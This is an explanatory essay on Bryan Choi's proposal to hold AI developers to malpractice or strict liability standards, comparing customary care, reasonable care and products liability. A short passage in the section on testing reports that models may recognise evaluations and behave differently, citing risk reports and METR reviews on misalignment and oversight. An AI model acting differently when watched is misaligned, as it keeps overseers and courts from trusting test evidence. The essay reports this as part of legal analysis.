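# Bryan Choi's "AI Malpractice" and professional liability for AI developers

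## What malpractice law is and which occupations it covers

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan H. Choi asks whether American courts should judge the people who build AI systems as they judge doctors and lawyers, by the customs of their own field. He argues that for now courts should apply strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Once AI work has become part of ordinary life, he thinks courts should apply the malpractice standard where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

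Choi was an associate professor of law and of computer science at Ohio State University when he wrote the article. He is now at the University of Colorado Law School, according to Lawfare's page *Bryan H. Choi*. He focuses on the individuals who choose the data, set up the training and test the result. He calls them AI modelers, though AI developers is the more common term. Earlier writers on AI liability mostly judged the system, either as something like a person or as a manufactured product. Choi turns to malpractice law because he judges the work that went into the system.

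### Negligence and industry custom

Malpractice is a type of negligence. CLIC's *Professional liability*, a Hong Kong legal guide, lists four elements that a plaintiff must prove in a negligence claim: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by falling below the required standard, the breach caused the harm, and the plaintiff suffered actual loss or damage. Common-law countries largely share these elements. The required standard is usually reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances.

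Courts admit evidence that a defendant followed the common practice of their trade, but following it is not a defence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Working radio receivers would have warned the crews, but receivers were not yet standard on tugs. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault anyway, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" (quoted in Peters 2024, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*). *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, Choi's 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a home inspector who works through the industry's standard checklist and fails to report a serious defect. The jury may decide that the checklist itself was deficient.

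### Customary care

Courts hold doctors and lawyers to a standard of customary care instead of reasonable care. The jury may consider whether the defendant followed a practice accepted in the profession, but not whether that practice was sensible. Choi lists several other rules that come with the customary care standard.

Jurors do not know a profession's customs, so the plaintiff normally has to prove them through an expert witness. No expert is needed when the error is a matter of common knowledge, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. An accepted practice need not be the most popular one, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought is protected from liability for doing so. According to Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, the defendant must identify the minority school and produce evidence that it exists, and the plaintiff must then persuade the jury that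 the approach is unacceptable. In many states, a plaintiff also needs a certificate of merit, which is a statement supporting the claim signed by a member of the profession. New Jersey's version, according to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, is an affidavit that the work "fell outside acceptable professional or occupational standards".

All of that helps defendants, but two other rules help plaintiffs. First, a professional cannot escape malpractice liability by having the client sign it away. The medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a section headed "No Waiver of Liability". Second, a client can recover purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to anyone or damage to property, which negligence law otherwise leaves mostly to contract. For example, a client can sue a lawyer for missing a filing deadline even if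 the client lost only money. A hospital whose billing software fails is usually limited to what its contract provides, so it has a reason to call the failure malpractice.

The mixture supports Choi's claim that customary care is neither a higher nor a lower standard than reasonable care. Many lawyers assume it is higher. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a guide for technology companies, defines malpractice in terms of "heightened duties". Choi replies that ordinary reasonable care already takes a defendant's knowledge and skill into account, so a merely heightened duty would add nothing. In malpractice, the profession decides what the duty requires, and it may demand more or less than a jury would.

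The customary standard can be more lenient or stricter than reasonable care, and Peters, a malpractice scholar who disapproves of it, gives medical examples of both. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision that customary treatment "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective", a leniency that ordinary businesses don't get. Yet a doctor who adopts a scientifically defensible new treatment before her colleagues do is at greater risk of liability under customary care than under reasonable care, because she has departed from custom. University physicians have told Peters that it was safer to follow their colleagues and use discredited methods.

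Scholars disagree about why courts granted this deference. Choi argues that courts were responding to the nature of the work, since doctors lose patients and lawyers lose cases however competent they are, and jurors find fault too easily afterwards. On his account, medicine and law had little prestige when courts created the doctrine, infighting weakened both professions, and public trust came later, if at all. Peters, by contrast, argues that doctors answered to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century and gained legal privileges as their social standing grew. Some judicial reasoning supports his view. The Arizona Supreme Court explained in 1985 that doctors may set their own standard, and automotive engineers may not, because courts trust doctors to put the protection of the public ahead of profit. Whatever the early history was, this reasoning is a problem for Choi, because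 if deference depends on trust, people who write software for a commercial employer have a much weaker claim to it.

### Why courts turned programmers away

American courts have "almost universally rejected" claims of software malpractice, as Tobey puts it; Choi's Communications of the ACM column has no exceptions at all. The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital*, from a federal trial court in New Jersey in 1992. "A profession is not a business," the judge wrote, and went on to list what sets a profession apart:

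- extensive formal training
- a licence as the condition of entry
- a code of ethics stricter than the standards of the marketplace
- a disciplinary system to enforce that code
- a duty to put social responsibility ahead of financial reward
- an obligation to behave as a member of an honourable occupation, even outside work

Software developers lacked these traits, so they were not professionals.

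Much of the computing world treated the list as a checklist. Universities tried to formalise accreditation standards, some engineers campaigned for state licences, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, approved major revisions to its code of conduct in the same year as the judgment. Choi thinks they had the order backwards, because an ethics code has little legal force until the occupation is recognised as a profession. A jury can find perfectly ethical conduct unreasonable in most occupations, but custom decides the case in a recognised profession, so a code that reflects what practitioners do can shape their legal duties.

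He also objects to the list itself. It comes from early twentieth-century sociologists who wanted to distinguish the "gentlemanly" callings of medicine, law and the clergy from common ones. Later critics called their approach "essentially atheoretical". In *AI Malpractice* he adds that medical and legal education were still unsettled when courts first applied the malpractice doctrine, so these traits can hardly have been why courts applied it. Courts also exclude many occupations that have since worked to acquire the traits.

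A 2020 restatement volume on economic harm adopted the list on the ground that clients of professionals run risks that contract law cannot control. Choi calls this circular, which seems too quick. Clients who cannot evaluate the work cannot bargain sensibly over it, which is a good reason to forbid waivers but a much weaker reason to let the profession's customs bind the jury.

Nobody has consistently defined which occupations malpractice law covers. Scattered court decisions have extended it to accountants, architects, engineers, social workers and sports coaches. The Second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, recommended adding pilots, machinists, electricians, carpenters, blacksmiths and plumbers. In 2025 the American Law Institute's members approved a section titled "Standard of Care for Professionals and Those Practicing Skilled Trades" for the miscellaneous volume of the *Restatement of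 the Law Third, Torts*.

### The three-factor test

Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, proposed a replacement that ignores the practitioner's credentials and looks at the work. Courts should treat an occupation as a profession when three things are true of it together:

1. The work needs judgment under uncertainty, because the science of the field does not settle what to do.
2. Serious harm is unavoidable even with competent work, as a result of that uncertainty.
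3. The service is essential to society, even though it sometimes ends badly.

The Communications of the ACM column explains the purpose of each condition. Practitioners whose competent work rarely hurts anyone, such as barbers, are rarely sued and need no special rule. An outsider can tell good work from bad if the science is settled. When society can do without an activity, it matters little whether fear of liability drives people out of it.

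A surgeon meets all three conditions. She is expected to operate on patients who may die whatever she does, competent colleagues can disagree about the right operation, and the sickest patients would suffer most if she stopped. An electrician doesn't meet all three. Faulty wiring can burn down a house, but best practice in the trade is highly uniform, so there is less doubt about which safety principle the electrician should have followed. Electricians have a great deal of expertise, but on this view they mostly don't need latitude for judgment. Tiger keepers face plenty of danger and uncertainty, but society could do without them if a legislature banned keeping tigers.

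Choi thinks software developers qualify. Any system of more than trivial size will contain faults that careful design and testing miss, and once a fault is found, an outsider can easily call the code careless. Liability under reasonable care then looks close to random. Choi's inclusion of software developers is his most contestable result, because it is not obvious that "software development" is one service when asking whether society needs it. Hospitals need software in a way that players of phone games do not. In his column, Choi allows customs to differ between, say, databases and systems that control machinery, and would let courts decide case by case who belongs to the profession. This addresses the variety of the work better than the question of whether society needs it.

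An occupation can also lose professional status. Choi reports that courts have "deprofessionalized" architects and engineers by second-guessing their experts and applying reasonable care. He is more interested in how occupations gain the status. In 1938 the drafters of the First Restatement classed aviation as ultrahazardous, and so subject to strict liability, because pilots could not reliably control their aircraft, crashes did grave harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Choi infers that an activity should move from strict liability to malpractice if it becomes essential while remaining dangerous and uncertain. He did not consider AI work essential in 2024, and he saw its position as roughly that of aviation in 1938.

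### Is customary care fading in medicine itself?

Medicine is the model for the whole scheme, but many states have been moving away from customary care as the medical standard. In a 2000 article, Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard, together about 40 percent of the states. By 2024 he put the figure at nearly half. He also cites a lawyer's survey of jury instructions, which found that most states had come to use a reasonably prudent physician standard or something like it. Even where custom is formally the standard, judges often let experts testify about "acceptable" care, partly because experts seldom know what share of doctors follow a given practice.

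Peters welcomes the change because custom can lag badly behind knowledge. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. He also disputes the fear of juries behind the doctrine. Patients win only about half of the trials that physician reviewers think they should win, and 10 to 20 percent of those the reviewers rate as weak. The reviewers disagree with one another in 25 to 30 percent of cases, which is more often than patients win the weak ones. These figures are evidence against Choi's premise that jurors are too quick to condemn a bad outcome. They do not refute it, because many of the verdicts presumably came from courts that still deferred to custom, and Peters himself attributes part of the doctors' success to better lawyers and to public suspicion of patients who sue.

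In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Courts often follow restatements but are not bound by them. Section 5 requires care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", so the test moves from what doctors do to what they consider competent. Nikolic, who works from the official text, notes that the drafters think these usually match. The drafters identify four situations in which prevailing practice may not settle what counts as competent care: the practice falls short of what doctors themselves regard as competent, no established approach exists, the practice is hard to discern, or special circumstances such as innovation or a crisis justify a departure.

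None of this lets a jury override the profession on its own. The test case is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court found an ophthalmologist negligent after a 32-year-old patient went blind from glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely screen patients under 40 because their risk was one in 25,000. The restatement's drafters include an illustration on similar facts, in which a plaintiff who offers a common-sense argument about costs and benefits but calls no expert loses. Hall (2025), one of the drafters, argues in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that *The T.J. Hooper* does not apply fully to professionals. He quotes a comment the Institute approved for professions generally, which says that where professionals agree on what the standard of care requires, "the jury may not second-guess that determination". Peters, who advised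 the drafters, would have preferred the words "reasonable physician". He believes the drafters feared that juries would invent medical norms.

How far evidence can override custom remains unclear. In one of the restatement's illustrations, a surgeon uses an older tourniquet technique that the plaintiff's expert says damages nerves. The surgeon is not liable because a respectable minority of competent physicians still uses the technique. Nikolic objects that the drafters never settle what should happen when there is strong evidence of avoidable harm and the minority continues the practice. Not all states have moved away from custom. New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis, and New Jersey's model instruction still measures a doctor against the skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician".

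Choi answers the objection by arguing that malpractice "collapses into ordinary negligence and serves no independent purpose" if it means only that courts hold a doctor to the level of the average doctor with the same training. This is sound as a point about definitions, but it gives a court no reason to keep deferring to the profession. That reason has to come from the three-factor test, by showing that outsiders cannot evaluate the work. Choi was also responding to Peters's 2000 article, and the restatement's drafters have since settled on a position between the two, in which the jury is bound by professionals' judgment but not by their habits. An occupation could pass all three parts of Choi's test and still be governed by this version of the rule, which lets an expert testify that most of her colleagues are doing the work wrong. Such testimony would be very useful to plaintiffs in a young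 field, where a practice can spread before anyone has tested it.

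## Choi's argument about AI developers, premise by premise

Choi thinks AI developers meet two parts of the three-factor test, though less clearly than software developers do: their work needs judgment, and it causes serious harm even when done competently. In 2024 he was not convinced that the work was essential to society, so he favours strict liability for now.

### Where AI developers use judgment

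A team writing conventional software works from the top down, deciding what the program must do, designing it, and writing every line of code to make the computer behave as intended. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, develops from the bottom up. It consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. In a face recogniser, the early layers respond to edges, later ones to eyes and lips, and the last one to a particular person. Nobody writes rules for recognising these features. Instead, a learning algorithm goes through the training examples repeatedly and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developer chooses the settings and the data beforehand and, if the result is poor, changes them and trains the network again.

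Choi therefore sees fewer human decisions for a court to examine than in ordinary software, and most of them come before training starts. The developer chooses an architecture, the overall structure of the network, and hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers and how much the weights change at each step. Bad settings can produce a model that never learns the task, or one that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. No theory predicts the best values, and trying every combination is impractical, so developers rely on trial and error.

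Choi calls hyperparameter tuning the "dark art" of the field, if the field has one, but he plays it down. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers 30 functions for deciding when a unit fires, but developers mostly use a few of them. Experiments suggest that most hyperparameters matter little for most datasets, and software can increasingly tune them automatically. However, the textbook he relies on says that networks often benefit from tuning forty or more hyperparameters.

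Data work involves judgment too. Someone has to choose the labels, and people who invent their own tend to write "bird" where "sparrow" would be more useful. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures, avoided this problem by starting from an existing hierarchy of labels and finding images to fit it. Developers who are short of data often augment it, for example by flipping images or replacing words with synonyms, and careless augmentation adds errors. Choi still regards most data work as routine, because companies give it to low-skilled workers or reuse old datasets. That is true of applying labels, but choosing them, or choosing whose dataset to reuse, takes judgment.

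His account also focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. AI companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety. Developers need considerable judgment to decide what to reward and when to slow down, but Choi describes only a few settings fixed at the start. Including that judgment would probably strengthen his case for treating developers as professionals.

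### Whether tests can replace that judgment

Choi expects AI experts to agree more over time than software experts have, largely because of testing. A developer typically holds back between a fifth and a half of the data, trains the model on the rest, and measures how often the model is right on the held-back data. Other standard measures include the number of false alarms and missed cases, and the average distance between a prediction and the true value.

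Choi argues that these numbers are informative because a neural network is a smooth mathematical function. Its output changes continuously with its input, so results on a sample of cases are evidence about the cases in between. Engineers rely on the same property when they test a few samples of a material for strength. Conventional code is discontinuous, so a program can work on a thousand inputs and fail on the next because of a fault on one path through the code. Nobody can test every path because the number of paths grows exponentially.

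Choi concedes that AI testing has many limits. Most metrics use historical data, which may not represent the world. Much of what a generative model produces has no easily defined correct answer. Models often do worse in real use than in tests, and malicious inputs can make them behave strangely. A company that keeps updating a model after release has to find some way to validate each change. High scores can also make a model seem to have found a pattern that doesn't exist, as with systems that claim to read character from faces. Choi still concludes that AI testing has more potential than software testing to give a court objective evidence of how careful the developer was.

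Even that modest version has two weaknesses. First, a continuous function can still change very steeply, so a tester cannot determine from continuity alone how many samples are enough. Second, negligence depends on the developer's conduct, which the model's score does not measure. A careful developer with a hard problem may get a worse score than a careless one with an easy problem.

Choi wrote before the evaluations of 2026, so applying his test to them goes beyond his claims. The most direct evidence on smoothness comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants. For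 the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

Models fail more often on these questions than in everyday use, because the benchmark's designers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. The results still show that success on one question is weak evidence of success on a closely related one, which is a problem for sampling. But Kelly and colleagues measured this unreliability precisely, using a test that another expert could repeat. A court would find such evidence useful, and most software testing can't provide it.

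Predicting what a model will do is harder when there is no answer key. Choi's argument assumes that the test cases represent the real world. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use, and then no selection of test cases is representative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic nevertheless argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, is low.

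METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that judgment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

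It is also hard to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these were not enough to establish such a limit. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, much of which had "multiple plausible interpretations". A court can order a company to hand over confidential evidence, but that would not help much if the experts who have seen it are unsure how to interpret it.

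If tests predict behaviour badly, developers' work needs more judgment than Choi thought, which strengthens the case for customary care over reasonable care. But customary care also depends on the profession having accepted practices. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies lack the shared understanding they would need even to discuss safety standards. In that part of the field, an expert witness could describe what each company does but would struggle to say what the profession accepts, so customary care might excuse almost anything.

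### Harm despite competent work

Choi sorts AI harms in a table. The columns separate incorrectness, where the model gets something wrong, from perpetuation, where it accurately reproduces a pattern that was already harmful. The rows separate accidents, intended harms and misuse the developer could have foreseen.

- **Accidents.** Self-driving collisions are his example of incorrectness. For perpetuation he gives recommendation algorithms, which push people further towards what they already liked.
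- **Intended harms.** Deepfake pornography is false by design. Discriminatory profiling, such as a hiring system that favours men because past employers did, perpetuates a real pattern.
- **Foreseeable misuse.** An attacker may exploit a hidden weakness to make a model misbehave, which is a case of incorrectness. A user may also pass off generated text as original work, and Choi files this plagiarism under perpetuation because the output follows its sources too closely.

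Choi calls some failures unavoidable because a model only approximates the world, so mismatches are bound to occur. The world also changes after training. A medical system trained in a well-funded hospital may fail in a poorly funded one, even if nobody made a mistake in building it.

This is convincing for accidents of incorrectness and fairly convincing for attacks, since no developer can foresee every exploit. But a developer can avoid intended harms by not intending them, as Choi acknowledges. Perpetuation is a serious problem, but the harm occurs even when the model is accurate, so it doesn't result from the scientific uncertainty his test requires. Perhaps two of the table's six examples clearly support the claim that competent AI work causes serious harm because the science is immature.

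The comparison with medicine is also weaker here than it looks. A surgeon who declines to operate leaves the patient with the disease, so a bad outcome may follow whatever she does, whereas an AI company that delays a release usually leaves people as they were. A self-driving car's collisions become unavoidable only once someone decides to put it on the road, and a jury may be able to judge that decision.

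Plenty of recent evidence shows that the harms are serious. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and patterns of risk across the industry. Whether competent work could have prevented such incidents is a separate question, but OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training afterwards, which suggests they thought more care was possible.

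### Essential or only widely used

People suffer acutely when they can't get a doctor, a lawyer or working software. In 2024 Choi saw no such dependence on AI. Most AI services improved something that already existed, and when one attracted public attention, as facial recognition did, cities often banned it. He also cites a 2019 estimate that the field had between 22,000 highly trained specialists and 300,000 practitioners worldwide. He took this small size as a sign that society did not yet depend on the field, though he notes that a small field may find it easier to agree on best practice.

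Choi bases his analogy with aviation in 1938 on this point. In comment g to section 520 of the First Restatement, the drafters wrote that flying had not yet become "either a common or an essential means of transportation". Early courts understood the promise of air travel but still made manufacturers and operators pay for every crash.

The word "or" matters in 2026 because AI is now common by any ordinary meaning of the word, so that part of the comment no longer supports strict liability. But AI can be common without being essential. Nearly everyone watches television, and few people would consider it as essential as surgery. A better test is what would happen if the service stopped. The answer varies by use, since "AI development" is no more a single service than software development is. A hospital that has reorganised its radiology department around a model would be in trouble, while a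 student who lost a chatbot would use the library instead.

Another difficulty with the analogy is that aviation became safer as well as essential. According to a 1951 law review note that Choi cites, strict liability for airlines was disappearing as the technology developed and flying became established as safe. That history fits a move to ordinary reasonable care at least as well as a move to malpractice. The 1965 restatement's recommendation to hold pilots to a professional standard gives Choi some support, but it concerned the people who fly aircraft, and he is applying the analogy to people who build AI.

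Choi also questions whether courts should let an occupation set its own standard when many of its leaders believe "that self-governance cannot work". Many of the field's leading figures had signed statements warning that AI could threaten human existence or asking for a pause in research. Choi likens the problem to the liar's paradox, since courts would be deferring to experts who advise against deference. His doubt has more force now that, as Cotra reports, a number of researchers and industry leaders want AI development to slow down soon. Cotra also argues for shared technical standards enforced across the industry.

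Choi's appeal to distrust of AI is hard to reconcile with his history of medicine and law, in which public trust was never a condition for the malpractice standard. If distrust did not disqualify nineteenth-century medicine, he needs to explain why it should count against AI. One possible answer, which he does not develop, is that the distrust of AI comes from its own practitioners and concerns whether anyone can control the technology. A call to slow the training of new models also does not show that society could do without the AI services it already has.

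### From the factors to the stages

Choi argues that if society can manage without a service, courts have little reason to worry about driving its providers away and can make whoever creates the danger pay for the injuries. This supports strict liability for AI developers today. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, deterring developers becomes a greater concern, and courts should move to some form of negligence. If experts agree on a baseline, jurors can apply reasonable care. Otherwise jurors would be guessing, so Choi would have courts apply customary care.

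Despite his article's title, Choi expects malpractice law to cover a shrinking share of AI developers' work, because he predicts that deep learning will "likely facilitate greater convergence and uniformity in expert knowledge". The 2026 evaluations suggest that this convergence is slower than he hoped, at least for the most capable models.

The first stage has a gap. An occupation that fails the three-factor test normally stays under ordinary reasonable care, as barbers do, but Choi relies on the aviation comment to place AI developers under strict liability instead. He also writes that whoever creates a risk is "ordinarily" expected to bear responsibility for the resulting injuries, but liability without fault is the exception in American tort law. His argument therefore requires AI to be dangerous in roughly the way an out-of-control aeroplane is. That is plausible for self-driving cars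 but much less so for a recommendation algorithm.

Choi's argument also leaves a gap for AI that is ordinary but not essential, which may describe most AI today. He would have courts stop applying strict liability once AI becomes ordinary, but his test allows malpractice only when the service is essential. On his premises, developers of ordinary, nonessential AI should be held to reasonable care even where experts disagree, but he never says so.

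### Crootof's objections

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in September 2024, agrees that strict liability is the best rule for the near term. Her criticisms concern the test, in which each factor depends on a vague word: uncertainty must be "substantial", harm "serious" and the service "essential". Negligence law has many vague words, especially "reasonable", but juries usually interpret them anew in each case. A judge chooses the standard of care, and that choice can become a precedent that is hard to reverse. She asks how the law should deal with the risk of locking in the wrong standard.

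Precedents on this point have changed for architects, engineers and, in many states, doctors. But the medical shift took decades, and AI methods can change completely within a few years. Slow change is especially a problem for Choi's scheme, because it relies on courts to recognise when AI has become ordinary and then, for each kind of work, when experts have begun to agree. Courts can act only when a suitable case reaches them, and a ruling based on the testing methods of 2026 might bind trial judges long after developers stopped using them.

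Crootof also finds the discussion of essential services "slightly perfunctory" compared with the detailed treatment of the other two factors. Her complaint is fair, and it matters more than she suggests because this is the one factor that leads Choi to strict liability. He spends about twenty pages on the work and its harms but fewer than three on this factor. He doesn't explain how to tell when a service has become essential, or whether courts should ask that question about AI as a whole.

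Finally, she asks whether one standard has to govern everything an AI developer does. Even in health care, she notes, a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription may be held to the ordinary reasonable person standard. Choi's article allows for this, since he would apply customary care to the "aspects that elude expert consensus" and reasonable care to the rest. But he leaves open how to divide a single case. Suppose a face recognition system identifies the wrong man, partly because the training data contained few faces like his and partly because of an unusual choice of architecture. Experts might agree that the data was inadequate but disagree about the architecture. The jury would then have to judge the choice of data for itself, defer to the profession on the architecture, and work out which caused the mistake.

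## Negligence, products liability and strict liability compared

Suppose a company releases a chatbot with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in physical injuries. A $2 million safeguard would remove the risk, but no competitor uses it and the company leaves it out. The injuries occur and the victims sue. Whether they win depends on which liability rule the court applies.

### One case under four rules

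Under the reasonable care standard, the jury can weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would have prevented. Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, turned this into a formula in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Here the expected loss is 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million, so leaving out a $2 million safeguard was negligent. The company can use its competitors' practice as evidence, but not as a defence.

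Under a customary care standard, the company would probably win because its developers did what everyone else in the field did. The victims would have their best chance in a court that followed the new medical restatement and heard an expert testify that competent developers consider the omission unacceptable.

Products liability covers defective designs, inadequate warnings and manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. The missing safeguard is a design issue. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that design defects were once subject to strict liability, but the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement moved them to a comparison of risk and utility closer to negligence. The plaintiff must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The victims would probably win, because the same chatbot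 with a $2 million safeguard is such a design, unless the safeguard would have made it much less useful.

Under strict liability the company pays $500 million because its chatbot caused the harm. The victims don't need to mention the safeguard.

If the safeguard costs $8 million, more than the expected loss, two of the results change:

| Rule | Safeguard costs $2 million | Safeguard costs $8 million |
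|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Liable | Not liable |
| Customary care | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Products liability (reasonable alternative design) | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable |

The answer under products liability would be less clear in some states. California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, also lets a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, the victims might win even if the safeguard cost $8 million.

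Under strict liability, the company would not buy the $8 million safeguard, because its expected liability of $5 million is lower. It might decide not to release the chatbot if the expected profit were below $5 million. None of the four rules has much effect on a company with few assets. If the company has less than $200 million to lose, a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy has a lower expected cost than the $2 million safeguard.

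In a real case, nobody would know that the probability of harm was 1 percent. The $2 million safeguard is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.4 percent, and the $8 million safeguard if it is above 1.6 percent. An expert who estimates 0.2 percent would reject both, and one who estimates 2 percent would accept either. Choi's worry about juries applies here, because jurors who know that the harm happened will tend to believe the higher estimate. But the industry's custom is also poor evidence of the probability, since competitors may be leaving out the safeguard because none has yet had to pay for doing so.

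Crootof's review for Jotwell gives the example of OpenAI, which in March 2023 published an account of its models' risks and its efforts to reduce them. The risks included help with cybercrime, misinformation, advice on self-harm and instructions for making weapons. Under reasonable care, the document would help a plaintiff prove that such harms were foreseeable, and a jury could find that the precautions were too weak or the release too wide. Under customary care, OpenAI could argue that it did far more than most similar companies, and more than custom required, because the field had no norms for responsible release.

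Reasonable care discourages companies from writing down the risks they know about, and customary care discourages the field from developing norms. Choi answers the concern about norms by noting that, under customary care, experts must still testify in court about what the custom is, and courts can still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. He suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

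### Judging the work or the product

Reasonable care and products liability give the same results in the table, but in his Lawfare essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) still prefers to judge people's conduct. A court can find a product defective without finding that anyone made a mistake, which he calls a legal fiction. He accepts that the fiction may be useful for goods that are final once they leave the factory. But an AI company may release a model for others to modify and then disclaim responsibility for what they do with it. When courts judge only the technology, he argues, engineers can "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others".

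Choi also doubts that an AI system is a "product" when teams of people continually manage it. Unlike a toaster, which has one design, a chatbot may change several times between an injury and the trial. If a company ignores a warning about a dangerous user, its failure is easier to describe as careless conduct than as a defect in the chatbot.

In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a student note in the NYU Law Review, Musser (2025) adds that looking for an alternative design often makes little sense for software. Most bugs cost little to fix once found, so a safer design nearly always exists in hindsight. The relevant question is how much the developer should have spent looking for bugs, which concerns the developer's conduct. The argument is weaker for AI models, because removing a bad behaviour may require retraining that costs a lot and makes the model worse at other things.

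Supporters of products liability consider it an advantage that liability does not depend on the manufacturer's conduct. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, whose 2023 Lawfare essay Musser quotes, argue that it makes manufacturers focus on whether the design is safe, "not on what steps the manufacturer has or has not taken". They warn that negligence might excuse a company that had followed inadequate industry guidelines. Catherine Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) starts from medical devices that use AI, a field where federal regulation and product liability suits already coexist.

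Their approach also makes the plaintiff's job easier. An injured user can test a chatbot or hire someone to do so, but would need a court order to reconstruct years of decisions inside an AI company. Choi wants courts to examine those decisions but says little about how an ordinary plaintiff would pay for that.

### A change of emphasis

In the article, Choi favours strict liability until AI becomes part of ordinary life. In the Lawfare essay, published later that year, he is more critical of strict liability and writes that "fault should be the default and the starting point" for conversations about AI accountability. Supporters of strict liability say it forces the party who knows most about a danger to use that knowledge or pay for the harm. Choi argues that if AI developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability is only a penalty.

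This understates what strict liability does. Victims still receive compensation, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for a safeguard nobody has found yet or to delay the release. Choi accepts part of this when he writes that strict liability should remain the preferred policy for critics who think AI is not ready for the public, and in the article he was close to being one of those critics.

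In the essay, Choi also gives customary care an earlier role. He calls it "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices are changing quickly and a single standard of reasonableness would be hard to define for so many companies and uses. He does not repeat the article's condition that the service must be essential to society. Without that condition, courts could apply customary care to AI developers today, which they could not do under the article's stages.

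Choi is sceptical of two higher standards. A fiduciary duty would require AI developers to put the interests of the people whose data they hold ahead of their own. A duty of "utmost care", like the one that applies to innkeepers and common carriers, would require the greatest possible caution. He can't see what developers would do differently under either, and he fears that utmost care would amount to strict liability in practice.

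### Who would pay

If the law continues to treat AI developers as ordinary employees, their employer is liable for their negligence at work and so has strong reasons to buy insurance and defend them in court. Choi expects some companies to reduce their exposure by using independent contractors for jobs such as cleaning data. If courts treat AI developers as professionals, each developer would probably need malpractice insurance, individually or through a group. No such policy existed when Choi wrote, and insurers would have to experiment with the price.

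The second arrangement fits the industry badly. Musser notes that malpractice liability ordinarily falls on individuals, while most software developers are salaried employees of large corporations. No engineer could pay $500 million, and no plausible personal insurance policy would cover it. The victims would still need the employer's money, and the developers' professional status wouldn't necessarily prevent them from recovering it, since hospitals are liable for the negligence of doctors they employ. Courts can examine what individual developers did, as Choi wants, without making those developers pay the damages.

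Insurance is difficult under any of the rules, because a software flaw exists in every copy and an insurer may face all the claims at once. Strict liability would add more claims. The abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, criticises mainstream tort theory for ignoring how much this expansion of liability would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance.

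### Three rival proposals

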